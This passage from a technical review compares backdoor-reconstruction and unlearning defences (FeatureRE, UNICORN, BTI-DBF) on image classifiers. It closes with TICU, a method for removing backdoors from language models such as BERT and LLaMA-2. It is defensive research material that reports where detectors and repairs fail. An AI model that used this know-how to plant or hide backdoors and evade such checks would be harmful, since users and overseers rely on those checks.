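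Later accounts often blur the distinction between unlearning with reconstructed pictures and flipping features, as FeatureRE does. Xu and colleagues, for example, introduce trigger reconstruction as a way to produce pictures for unlearning and discuss FeatureRE as one of the leading methods, though their review of earlier work correctly says that it flips features. The distinction matters when reading comparisons, because a later paper that fine-tunes a model on pictures from FeatureRE's U-Net is testing the reconstruction for a purpose that Wang and colleagues never used it for.

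In their own removal tests, the flip left almost no attack success and barely changed benign accuracy (BA). How well it works depends on the size of the mask. They varied the size on CIFAR-10 models with a WaNet backdoor, which had an average BA of 91.84% and an ASR of 98.17% before the repair:

| Mask size | Activations flipped (of 8,192) | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 82 | 91.92% | 57.75% |
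| 2% | about 164 | 91.87% | 0.50% |
| 3% | about 246 | 91.85% | 0.06% |
| 4% | about 328 | 91.82% | 0.06% |
| 5% | about 410 | 91.79% | 0.04% |
| 6% | about 492 | 91.65% | 0.00% |
| 7% | about 573 | 90.08% | 0.00% |

With a 1% mask, the trigger still works more than half the time. At 2% it almost never does, and accuracy doesn't fall noticeably until 7%. This range of workable sizes supports the idea that the backdoor depends on a small group of activations that matter little for classifying clean images. But these results cover only one attack on one dataset, and a defender couldn't make such a table, because measuring the ASR requires the real trigger. Wang and colleagues had results like these when they chose their 5% default, and another attack might need a different size.

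The other settings have little effect on the repair. Changing the limit on image change from 0.05 to 0.35, or the limit on spread from 0.10 to 0.50, kept the ASR between 0.02% and 0.08%. With only five clean pictures per class, the ASR was still 0.08%, although accuracy dipped to 91.03%.

### How well it detects backdoors

To test detection, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each of four attacks. The BadNets trigger was a 3-by-3 yellow patch in the upper left corner, and the filter attack used Instagram's Nashville filter. The defender had 10 clean pictures per class, or 100 in total.

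They compared FeatureRE with four earlier methods: ABS, which scans a model by stimulating single neurons, and DeepInspect, TABOR and K-Arm, which look for a static trigger in pixel space. The table shows the share of the 40 models that each method classified correctly and, in brackets, how many of the 20 backdoored models it found. Since half the models are clean, a method that flags nothing scores 50%.

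| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% (18) | 95% (20) | 93% (20) | 100% (20) | 98% (20) |
| Filter | 83% (13) | 60% (6) | 55% (5) | 50% (0) | 93% (18) |
| WaNet | 78% (11) | 73% (11) | 50% (3) | 73% (9) | 93% (18) |
| Input-aware | 58% (3) | 55% (4) | 50% (3) | 55% (2) | 95% (19) |

Feature space brings no benefit on the patch trigger, where K-Arm classified every model correctly and FeatureRE raised one false alarm. FeatureRE does better than the other methods on the remaining triggers. Its lead is largest on input-aware triggers, where it found 19 of the 20 backdoored models and no other method found more than 4. ABS did fairly well on filter triggers, which its designers had in mind.

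The pixel methods still worked on some warping triggers. ABS and DeepInspect each detected 11 of the 20 WaNet models, and K-Arm detected 9. The detected models may have learned the pixel-level artefacts that Nguyen and Tran described.

On MNIST and GTSRB, with 10 backdoored and 10 clean models per dataset, FeatureRE detected WaNet backdoors with 90% accuracy, while the best other method reached 75%. Wang and colleagues report an overall detection accuracy of 93%, which is the average of these two results and the four on CIFAR-10.

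The paper also compares FeatureRE with two methods that train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, without reconstructing a trigger. Against WaNet, ULP scored 53% to FeatureRE's 93%, and Meta-classifier scored 80% to FeatureRE's 95%. Such methods depend on the models they learned from, so they can easily fail on an unfamiliar attack.

The tests on other attacks were smaller, with 10 backdoored and 10 clean CIFAR-10 models for each attack. FeatureRE detected all 10 SIG models, 9 of the all-to-all models and 8 of the clean-label ones, with one false alarm for each attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean-label attack is harder to detect because its features mix with benign ones.

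The ISSBA test used a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FeatureRE found 4 of the 5 backdoored models and cleared all 5 clean ones. This is encouraging, since ISSBA's noise differs from picture to picture, but with only five backdoored models, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

FeatureRE also worked reasonably well on other networks, with accuracy never below 80% across seven attacks and five architectures. On Wide-ResNet34, a larger network, accuracy averaged 91% on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, again with only five backdoored and five clean models per attack. FeatureRE raised no false alarms there, and its weakest results were on the all-to-all and clean-label attacks, where it detected three of the five backdoored models for each.

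### Settings, layers and running time

Loosening the limits makes FeatureRE find more backdoors but raise more false alarms. On the input-aware models, with an image limit of 0.05, it found 18 of the 20 backdoors with no false alarms, while with 0.35 it found all 20 but wrongly flagged 3 clean models. Overall accuracy stayed at 90% or above for every setting Wang and colleagues tried. The number of clean pictures matters more. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 10 per class, probably because the U-Net starts to overfit, and hardly improved with more. Detection therefore needs more clean pictures than the repair, which worked with five.

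Where to split the model also makes a difference. Averaged over the four main attacks, accuracy rose steadily towards the end of the network:

| Split after convolutional layer | Average detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9th | 86.50% |
| 11th | 87.75% |
| 13th | 89.50% |
| 15th | 94.00% |
| Last | 94.75% |

Wang and colleagues explain this by citing earlier research that found deeper layers keep different concepts more separate. They argue that any successful backdoor must be orthogonal to the benign features by the last convolutional layer, since mixing the two would reduce either accuracy or attack success. Their evidence that this separation is necessary is weak. When they trained models specifically to break it, the attack became less effective but still worked most of the time, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%.

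On a machine with professional graphics cards of the time, a full scan of a ResNet-18 took 531 seconds (about 9 minutes) on CIFAR-10 and 8,935 seconds (about two and a half hours) on the 200-class ImageNet subset, even with K-Arm's scheduler skipping unpromising labels. Each label took roughly 50 seconds on both datasets, so the total time grows with the number of labels. Most of that time goes into training a U-Net and a mask for labels that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

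## UNICORN: the trigger as a patch in a learned representation of the image

In 2023, four of the five FeatureRE researchers went back to describing the trigger as a change to the image. Their method, UNICORN, uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but applies them to a transformed version of the image instead of to its pixels. Wang and colleagues define every trigger as a mask and a pattern in some representation of the image, so a method that also searches for the representation could reconstruct patches, filters and warps.

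### One formula for every trigger

Let $\phi$ be a function that converts a picture into another representation without losing any information, and let $\phi^{-1}$ convert it back. With a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$, the triggered version of a picture $x$ is

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula, which covers patches and blended images. Wang and colleagues put filters in "signal space", warps in "feature space" and colour quantization in "numerical space". They don't write out a $\phi$ for these three, but simple examples show how each could work.

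For example, a filter can brighten an image by raising every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 0.8. This turns 0.25 into 0.33 and 0.64 into 0.70. A mask and pattern can only change each pixel value linearly, so they cannot reproduce this filter in pixel space. But if $\phi$ takes the logarithm of each value, the filter multiplies every entry of $\phi$'s output by 0.8, which is the same as applying a mask of 0.2 and a pattern of 0.

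For quantization, $\phi$ could split each pixel value into the nearest permitted level and a remainder. A value of 100 becomes level 12 with a remainder of 1.3, and 104 becomes level 13 with a remainder of −2.9. The trigger overwrites every remainder with 0, which gives 98.7 and 106.9 after converting back. (This leaves out BppAttack's dithering.)

Treating a warp as a patch requires a representation that separates what the picture shows from how far its content has moved. Ordinary pictures would have a displacement of zero, and the trigger would overwrite that with the attacker's displacements. This only works if no warped picture is also an ordinary one. For example, the four-pixel row (0, 0, 9, 0) can be an ordinary picture, but it is also (0, 9, 0, 0) shifted by one pixel, so it would need displacements of both zero and one. This is probably less of a problem for real photographs, since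 a WaNet model can tell warped pictures from ordinary ones.

With enough freedom to choose $\phi$, a defender can use the formula to describe almost any change to an image, including changes unrelated to a backdoor. The method therefore depends on the limits it places on the search.

### The search and its four limits

UNICORN trains two U-Nets, $P$ to stand in for $\phi$ and $Q$ to stand in for $\phi^{-1}$. For each candidate target label, it adjusts both networks, the mask and the pattern together, so that the model gives the label to the triggered pictures $x' = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x) + m\odot t\big)$. Four limits apply:

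| What the search limits | Default limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between $Q(P(x))$ and $x$ | Below 0.01 | Without a trigger, the two networks should return the original picture |
| Size of the mask | Below 10% of the representation | The trigger should occupy a small part of it |
| SSIM between $x'$ and $x$ | Above 0.85 | Triggered pictures should look like the originals |
| Disentanglement loss | Below 0.5 | The trigger should still work alongside another picture's features |

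SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. As in FeatureRE, the search adds a penalty whenever a solution breaks a limit. By default, the penalty drops to zero once the solution is back within that limit.

The 10% limit applies to the learned representation, so a trigger that changes every pixel can still satisfy it if the representation is compact enough. The logarithm in the filter example is not compact enough, because its mask has a size of 20%.

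The first limit stops the networks from changing pictures by themselves, so any change has to come from the mask and pattern. But it only covers the representations of ordinary pictures. Once the pattern is in place, $Q$ can change each picture differently, for example by moving its content around, which is how one fixed pattern can represent a warp. This freedom also means the search could find a change that fools the model without using the backdoor. The disentanglement limit is meant to prevent that.

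### Joining the features of two pictures

Like the released FeatureRE code, the disentanglement loss takes some hidden features from a triggered picture and the rest from a different, clean picture, and still demands the target label. With $A$ for the feature extractor, $B$ for the head, $z$ for the other picture and $m_f$ for a feature mask, the loss is

$$\ell\Big(y_t,\;B\big(m_f\odot A(x') + (1-m_f)\odot A(z)\big)\Big) + \lVert m_f\rVert$$

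UNICORN also learns the feature mask and limits it to 10% of the features, which by default come from the last convolutional layer. The threshold of 0.5 applies to the first term and corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target label.

In the three-feature model used to explain FeatureRE, the true class scores $a_1$ and the target label scores $a_2 + 2a_3$. Suppose a triggered picture has the features (3, 1, 4), another picture has (5, 2, 0), and the mask selects the third feature. Taking the third feature from the triggered picture and the rest from the other picture gives (5, 2, 4), so the target label outscores the true class 10 to 5. Like FeatureRE's success test, the loss rejects changes that work only by damaging the picture's own content.

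Wang and colleagues base this on the claim that triggered images share a specific value along one direction in feature space, and that this value produces the target label regardless of the other features. They tested the second part on only one model, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 backdoored with a patch, the simplest kind of trigger. When they kept the trigger-sensitive part of the features and replaced the rest with values from 100 random clean images, the attack still worked 95.32% of the time.

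The loss doesn't enforce the first half of the claim, because it has no term that makes the selected features equal across pictures. FeatureRE, by contrast, limits their spread to keep them near one hyperplane. UNICORN only requires that the selected features be enough to produce the target label, which is closer to what an attack needs.

FeatureRE's mask and pattern describe hidden activations, while UNICORN's describe the input. FeatureRE uses its U-Net to find activations that a real picture could produce, and UNICORN uses hidden features only to constrain the search. UNICORN tests a trigger by running the whole triggered picture through the full model, while FeatureRE inserts features into the model's head. A successful UNICORN trigger therefore produces pictures that the full model misclassifies, which unlearning requires.

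### How often the reconstructed triggers work

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN against eight attacks on nine network architectures, using CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The defender had 10 clean pictures per class. The researchers applied each reconstructed trigger to test pictures that the search hadn't used, and counted how often the model gave the target label.

The average was 95.60%, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US research programme that funded the work, still cites that figure. It is the mean of the four spaces' averages, so the single warp attack counts as much as the three filters together. Results for individual models ranged from 82.29% (BppAttack on MobileNetV2) to 100% (the warp attack on DenseNet121).

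The comparison with earlier methods used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The pixel-space methods were Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, TABOR and a 2022 method called Topological.

| Trigger | Four pixel-space methods | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 89.47–94.57% | 99.61% |
| Blended image | 88.24–91.74% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 86.93–91.32% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63–69.94% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 63.54–67.46% | 94.57% |
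| Moon filter | 68.01–73.93% | 97.50% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.90–64.86% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 49.01–60.18% | 99.33% |

The gap is small for pixel triggers and large for all the others. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the older methods assuming that a trigger is a small, static pattern. That may not be the full explanation, because Neural Cleanse normally lets its stamp grow until it works on more than 99% of the clean pictures. It had only 100 clean pictures to learn from, so some of its stamps may not have worked on new ones.

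The comparison also supports UNICORN less clearly than the table suggests. It leaves out input-aware triggers and ISSBA, tests only all-to-one attacks, and omits FeatureRE from the methods compared.

UNICORN flags a model as backdoored if the trigger it reconstructs for any label works more than 90% of the time. On 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet-18 models per attack, it was right 95% of the time for patches, 97.5% for the 1977 filter and 92.5% for warps. FeatureRE had scored 98%, 93% and 93% on similar tests, so UNICORN's more general description of triggers brought no clear gain in detection. Its search took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse's.

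UNICORN can also scan an image encoder that has no labels, if the defender has one reference picture of the target class. It searches for a trigger that makes the embeddings of pictures carrying it resemble the reference picture's embedding. On encoders with a white-square backdoor, the reconstructed triggers worked 97.01% of the time in classifiers built on those encoders, compared with 97.87% for the real trigger.

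### What the disentanglement limit contributes

Wang and colleagues report that removing the disentanglement limit lowered the average success rate on a CIFAR-10 EfficientNet-B0 from 94.25% to 64.56%, though the eight individual results without the limit average 65.0%. The success rate fell most for the Kelvin filter, from 95.54% to 55.42%.

This result is surprising because removing the limit only gives the search more triggers to choose from, so the best available trigger can't get worse. The limit must help the search find triggers that work on new pictures, perhaps because joining features from different pictures makes it harder to overfit to a small clean set.

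The limit helps little without the learned representation. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tested it on the 1977 filter, the success rate rose only from 63.63% to 70.35%, and detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%. Without the separate SSIM limit, the triggered pictures became so distorted that their main content was hard to recognise.

### Working triggers and planted triggers

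A high attack success rate shows that the reconstructed change fools the model, but a change unlike the real trigger could do that too. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) calls a reconstructed trigger successful if it has a high attack success rate and faithful if it is close to the real trigger. UNICORN's main results measure only whether its reconstructed triggers are successful.

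Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructed triggers may differ from the planted ones. They argue that this happens because backdoors are imprecise, so a similar trigger can also activate them, especially outside pixel space. The example pictures look encouraging, with UNICORN recovering a yellow patch in the correct corner for a patch backdoor on ImageNet. For the other attacks, it made changes across the whole image, as the real triggers do.

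The detection test gives some evidence that UNICORN's triggers depend on a backdoor. If UNICORN could easily produce a working trigger for any model, it would have flagged most of the clean models, but it flagged only one in 20. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later reported more false alarms.

As a more direct check, the appendix gives the cosine similarity between the hidden features that the real and reconstructed triggers produce, for four attacks on the EfficientNet-B0. The last column gives the results with a much looser disentanglement limit of 10 instead of 0.5.

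| Trigger | Success of reconstructed trigger | Feature similarity | Similarity with looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.95% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1977 filter | 92.42% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 85.93% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| BppAttack | 95.89% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The reconstructed BppAttack trigger works more often than the reconstructed warp but resembles the real one less, so success rate doesn't reliably indicate similarity here. The last column is better evidence for the disentanglement limit than the drop in success rates, because it suggests that the limit steers the search towards the planted trigger. However, it's hard to judge a similarity of 0.69 because Wang and colleagues don't report how similar the features of clean and triggered pictures are to begin with.

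The similarity also depends on settings that a defender must choose without knowing the trigger. With a mask limit of 1% instead of 10%, the similarity fell to 0.46 for the patch and 0.38 for the filter. With five clean pictures per class instead of ten, it stayed at 0.88 for the patch but fell to 0.60 for BppAttack.

Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a removal experiment. Wang and colleagues mention repairing models as one use for reconstructed triggers, but they never fine-tune a model on UNICORN's pictures or flip the features its mask selects. The 95.60% is the success rate of the defender's trigger before any repair, so it does not measure how often the attacker's trigger would work afterwards.

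An imperfect match might still be enough for unlearning. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that if the defender knows the target label, unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers can bring the attack success rate below 30%. That is still well above chance on CIFAR-10, and the paper also found that repair was better when the trigger was reconstructed more precisely.

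## BTI-DBF: isolating benign features, then training the model to ignore the trigger

Xu, Huang and colleagues published BTI-DBF, short for "backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features", in 2024. It combines feature-space reconstruction with unlearning, whereas FeatureRE blocks a backdoor without retraining the model, and Wang and colleagues never used UNICORN's triggers to repair a model. BTI-DBF first identifies the features the model uses to classify ordinary pictures, then looks for the trigger among the remaining features.

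### Why start with the benign features

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN start by guessing the target label and the form of the trigger, and the defender has no triggered images to check these guesses against. Xu and colleagues argue that these methods are therefore slow, because each label needs its own search, and inaccurate, because the real trigger may not have the assumed form. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists similar limitations of trigger reconstruction: it assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, and it needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning.

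The defender has ordinary images with correct labels, which provide direct evidence about the benign features. BTI-DBF uses these images to find the benign features and treats the remaining features as possibly part of the backdoor.

This still assumes that the two kinds of features can be told apart. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues call this their only assumption about the backdoor features. They don't assume that these features are few or have fixed values.

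### The mask: what the model needs for ordinary pictures

BTI-DBF splits the model into $A$ and $B$ in the same place as FeatureRE. It then searches for a feature mask $m$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each activation. In FeatureRE a high number marks a backdoor feature, but here it marks a benign one. Over the clean pictures $x$ with true labels $y$, the search minimises

$$L\big(B(A(x)\odot m),\,y\big)\;-\;L\big(B(A(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

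where $L$ is the classification error. The first term is small if the head can classify the picture correctly from the features that the mask keeps. The second term has a minus sign, so the search tries to make the head fail when it gets only the remaining features.

In the three-feature model from the explanation of FeatureRE, the true class scores $a_1$, the target label scores $a_2 + 2a_3$, and the trigger raises $a_3$. Suppose the clean set contains the picture (3, 1, 0) and an ordinary picture of the target class, (1, 2, 0). The head needs $a_1$ to recognise the first picture and $a_2$ to recognise the second, so the mask should keep both. The third feature is 0 in both pictures, so its mask value has no effect on either term and stays at its starting value, which is 0 in the published algorithm. The search therefore ends with the mask (1, 1, 0), which excludes the backdoor feature even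 though the search used no pictures containing the trigger.

FeatureRE limits its mask to 5% of the features by default, whereas BTI-DBF determines the number of benign features during its search. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the defender doesn't know how much of the layer the backdoor occupies.

### The generator: change everything else

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a U-Net, $G$, to turn a clean picture into a triggered one. The U-Net's objective is

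$$\big\lVert (A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\rVert \;-\; \big\lVert (A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\rVert,\qquad \lVert x-G(x)\rVert\le\tau$$

The first term penalises changes to the benign features. The second rewards changes to the other features, and the limit $\tau$ keeps the new picture close to the original. If the difference between the two pictures exceeds $\tau$ during training, the U-Net is updated only to reduce that difference until it is back within the limit.

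Lower scores are better. For the picture (3, 1, 0) and the mask (1, 1, 0), a U-Net that changes nothing scores 0. One that wipes out the object and produces (0, 1, 0) scores 3. One that produces (3, 1, 4), as the real trigger does, scores −4, so the search moves towards the trigger.

FeatureRE and UNICORN both search for a change that produces a particular label, but neither term in BTI-DBF's objective requires the model to misclassify the new picture. BTI-DBF relies on the backdoor being the easiest way to change the remaining features a lot while changing the picture only a little. This is plausible because the attacker trained the model to react strongly to a small change, but another weakness in the model could also satisfy the objective.

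The choice of layer matters much more than it did for FeatureRE. Xu and colleagues trained 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, ran BTI-DBF five times on each, and counted the runs in which the generated images got the attacker's target label more often than any other. With patch triggers, this happened in at least 94% of runs at every layer they tried. With input-aware triggers, it happened in 100% of runs at the last convolutional layer but only 16% at the 15th, where random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They suggest that a network needs more layers to memorise complicated triggers, which would mean that the benign features can't be separated from the backdoor at earlier layers. The limit on image change, $\tau$, also matters, and the method worked best with values between 0.2 and 0.3.

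### No scan over labels

The mask objective uses only the true labels of clean pictures, and the generator objective uses no labels at all, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the optimization for each candidate target label. To find the target label, the defender can run the generated pictures through the model afterwards and see which label it predicts most often.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the reconstruction time to about 60 seconds, while UNICORN took more than 20 times as long. Xu, Liu and colleagues, a different group who introduced the detector BAN, measured 77 seconds for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. BTI-DBF takes longer on larger datasets because it has more and bigger images to process. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the same group measured 5,793 seconds, or about 97 minutes.

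BTI-DBF doesn't need a target label, which also makes all-to-all attacks easier to handle, because the trigger only has to change some non-benign features. When Xu and colleagues tested five all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, unlearning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 65–92% to at most 2.8%.

### The unlearning loss

BTI-DBF then fine-tunes the whole model, with weights $w$, on pairs of pictures. Each pair consists of a clean picture and its generated, triggered version. The loss is

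$$L\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)\;+\;L\big(f_w(G(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\big\lVert A(x)-A(G(x))\big\rVert$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean pictures. The second trains the model to give the generated picture its true label, as Neural Cleanse does with its stamped pictures. The third is small if the two pictures have nearly the same features.

A model could satisfy the second term without losing its backdoor feature. In the three-feature example, the triggered picture (3, 1, 4) scores 3 for the true class and 9 for the target label. If fine-tuning lowers the head's weight on $a_3$ from 2 to 0.25, the target label scores only 2 and the model classifies the picture correctly. But the feature extractor still reacts to the trigger, so a stronger trigger that raised $a_3$ to 9 would give the target label 3.25, above the true class's 3, and the attack would work again.

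The third term rules out this solution. The distance between (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 4) is 4 whatever the head does with the features, so only changing the feature extractor can reduce it. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the extractor to produce the same features with and without the trigger. An extractor that gave every picture identical features would also have a distance of zero, but it would do badly on the first term because the head couldn't tell the classes apart.

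FeatureRE, by contrast, leaves the extractor unchanged, so the defender has to apply the flip every time the model runs. After BTI-DBF's unlearning, the defender can discard the mask and the U-Net and keep an ordinary classifier with new weights.

Unlearning changes all the weights, which can reduce accuracy, and the extractor learns to ignore only the triggers that the U-Net produces. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* points out that the recovered trigger is not guaranteed to be the attacker's. BTI-DBF also needs more data than FeatureRE. Xu and colleagues used 5% of the training images, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10, while FeatureRE used 100 images for detection. With 1% of the training images, BTI-DBF's results were weaker but still good.

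### Repeating the search as the model changes

After one round of unlearning, the model may ignore the U-Net's trigger but still react to the real one. BTI-DBF therefore takes the partly repaired model, resets the mask to zero, finds the benign features again, trains the U-Net further and does more unlearning. The paper uses five of these cycles, each with 20 passes over the clean set for the mask, 30 for the U-Net and 20 for the model. The sample command in the code that Xu, Huang and colleagues released uses 30 passes for the model instead of 20.

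Two ablations each leave out one part of the method to show how much the repetition and the mask contribute. The table gives the attacker's ASR on CIFAR-10. In the version without a mask, every mask value is 0, so the U-Net is trained to change all the features as much as possible.

| Trigger | Before repair | No mask | One cycle only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.88% | 35.08% | 21.54% | 1.36% |
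| Blended noise | 97.31% | 18.58% | 31.79% | 7.92% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.59% | 28.39% | 10.51% | 0.94% |
| Input-aware | 99.41% | 33.87% | 6.84% | 1.22% |
| BppAttack | 99.99% | 84.44% | 42.31% | 5.02% |

Repeating the cycle makes a large difference on patches, blended noise and BppAttack. It also reduces accuracy, but by less than two percentage points. For the input-aware trigger, one cycle was already nearly enough. Part of the improvement could come from longer training rather than updating the trigger, because five cycles include five times as much fine-tuning as one, and Xu and colleagues don't report a single cycle with the same total amount.

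Without a mask, the results are surprisingly good on every trigger except BppAttack's. A U-Net that changes all the features as much as possible produces general adversarial images, much as I-BAU does, but with a separate change for each image. Training against these images removes a good part of most backdoors. The mask accounts for the rest of the reduction, and for nearly all of it on BppAttack.

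One reviewer argued that an inexact trigger might be better for unlearning than an exact one. If the real trigger is a 3-by-3 yellow square, the reviewer reasoned, training on yellow squares of various shapes and sizes should make the model more robust than training on that square alone. In the *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues replied that this doesn't necessarily follow, because existing methods often fail to find even the right target label, in which case a defender might as well train on a random pattern. Still, the gains from repeating their own procedure may come partly from the kind of variety the reviewer described, since over five cycles the model trains on a series of somewhat different triggers.

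### Cleaning the picture instead of the model

A second version of BTI-DBF cleans the classifier's inputs instead of changing the classifier. It trains another U-Net to undo the first one's changes, so that a generated picture regains its true label and its original features and pixels. The same requirements apply to clean pictures, which should pass through unchanged. Without these requirements, accuracy fell sharply because the U-Net distorted whole pictures. The defender runs every incoming picture through this purifier before classifying it. A picture whose label changes after purification probably carried a trigger.

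This version depends heavily on an accurate reconstruction, since the purifier only learns to remove what the first U-Net adds. Xu and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.00% on blended noise and 1.11% on a clean-label attack with CIFAR-10. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested the purifier in *REFINE* and found ASRs of 61.52% and 88.92% on the same kinds of attack. Three of the BTI-DBF researchers also co-wrote *REFINE*, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. In *REFINE*'s example pictures, the reconstructed patch looked like the real one and the purifier removed it, but the reconstructed blend looked very different from the real one and the purifier left much of the real blend in place.

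### When the mask fills up

Xu, Liu and colleagues object that the mask objective does not penalize the size of the mask, so the search can satisfy it by marking nearly every feature as benign. The head then classifies clean images correctly with the kept features because it has nearly all of them, and fails with the remaining features because there are so few.

The size of that second error supports their explanation. A model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has an average error of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. In one series of tests on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, the mask's values added up to 8,189 out of a possible 8,192, and the error on the remaining features was also 2.30. The second term was rewarding a nearly empty set of features rather than features that mislead the model.

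A backdoor feature that is sometimes active on clean pictures can make this worse. If an ordinary picture of the target class has the features (1, 2, 1), then $a_3$ helps the head classify it correctly. This can lead the search to include $a_3$ in the mask along with the benign features.

A mask with every value at 1 also undermines the next step, because the generator objective then only penalises changes to the image. The best U-Net therefore returns each image unchanged, and unlearning on those images is the same as more training on clean data.

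Xu, Liu and colleagues add a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i m_i$, to the mask objective so that the mask includes a feature only if its benefit to the objective outweighs the penalty. They tested detection with and without the penalty on 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each attack. For one model of each kind, the table also shows how much of the layer the mask left for the backdoor, calculated as 8,192 minus the sum of the mask's values.

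| Trigger | Left outside mask, no penalty | Models detected, no penalty | Left outside mask, with penalty | Models detected, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 138 | 5 (25%) | 5,933 | 18 (90%) |
| Blended noise | 74 | 0 (0%) | 6,107 | 20 (100%) |
| Warp (WaNet) | 489 | 7 (35%) | 791 | 18 (90%) |
| Input-aware | 297 | 19 (95%) | 293 | 20 (100%) |
| BppAttack | 932 | 20 (100%) | 1,044 | 20 (100%) |

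The detection results are strong evidence that something goes wrong without the penalty, and neither version raised a false alarm on 20 clean models. The mask sizes are harder to interpret. Detection worked on the input-aware model even though its mask was nearly as full as the BadNets model's, which added up to 8,054 of 8,192. FeatureRE could disable a warp backdoor by flipping about 164 activations, so a mask that leaves out only 2% of the layer could be correct if it leaves out the right activations. The warp models were detected only a third of the time, although their masks fell 489 short of full, so how full the mask is can't be the whole explanation.

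The penalty doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of features either. With the penalty, the mask for the BadNets model left out 5,933 activations, and the head could still classify clean pictures well from those alone, with an error of 0.26. So most of the features the repaired method treats as possible backdoor features must be benign. The penalty seems to help by giving the U-Net enough features to work with.

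It is also sensitive to its weight. In the same series of tests, a weight of 0.7 gave a mask of 7,898, 0.8 gave 597, and 0.9 gave 22, when the kept features could no longer classify anything. Xu, Liu and colleagues use 0.75. A defender can find such a value without knowing the trigger by watching the size of the mask, but has little room for error.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the number of warp models detected from 6 to 9 out of 10 and removed three false alarms. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has smaller images, it raised that number only from 4 to 6 and lowered the number of input-aware models detected from 9 to 8. The repaired method also wrongly flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 models.

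These findings seem to contradict Xu, Huang and colleagues, who found the right target label in every run on patch and blended triggers, but the two groups measured different things. Xu, Huang and colleagues tested only models known to have a backdoor and checked which label was most common among the generated pictures. A trigger that moved a modest share of the pictures to the target label would pass that test, but it might not be enough to flag a suspect model. The earlier tests also used a 2-by-2 patch and 10% noise, while the later ones used a 3-by-3 patch and 20% noise.

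BTI-DBF has also had mixed results against triggers that cover the whole image. A reviewer predicted that it would fail on a chessboard pattern, but Xu, Huang and colleagues reduced that trigger's ASR to 0.00%. However, *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that BTI-DBF couldn't reconstruct a different dense, image-wide trigger.

The dense mask is a serious problem for unlearning if it leaves the U-Net no features to change. In the BAN paper's removal tests, the blended-noise trigger still worked 100% of the time after BTI-DBF's unlearning, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Those tests used the original objective. The paper reports how the penalty affects detection, but not whether it improves removal.

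### The same idea in text classifiers

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) have since used invariance training on language models. Their method, TICU, also trains on pairs of clean and triggered inputs. They tested it only on text, using two fairly small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2. Each model classified film reviews, social media posts or news articles. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase, or an unusual sentence structure.

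Their starting point is a problem with gradient ascent, which pushes a model away from the attacker's label. Lowering the probability of one label raises the others, so the trigger may simply start to produce a different wrong label. The ASR doesn't reveal this, because it counts only the original target. BTI-DBF avoids the problem by training on true labels. TICU avoids it by asking for the same prediction with and without the trigger. With $p$ and $q$ for the model's predicted probabilities on the clean text $x$ and the triggered text $x^t$, and $h$ for its hidden representation, the loss is

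$$L(p,y)+\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second brings the two predictions together using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third aligns the hidden representations, like the last term of BTI-DBF's loss, but compares only their directions. Unlike BTI-DBF's term, it treats (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) as identical. The fourth keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, and BTI-DBF has no similar term. No term pushes unrelated examples apart, despite the word "contrastive" in the name.

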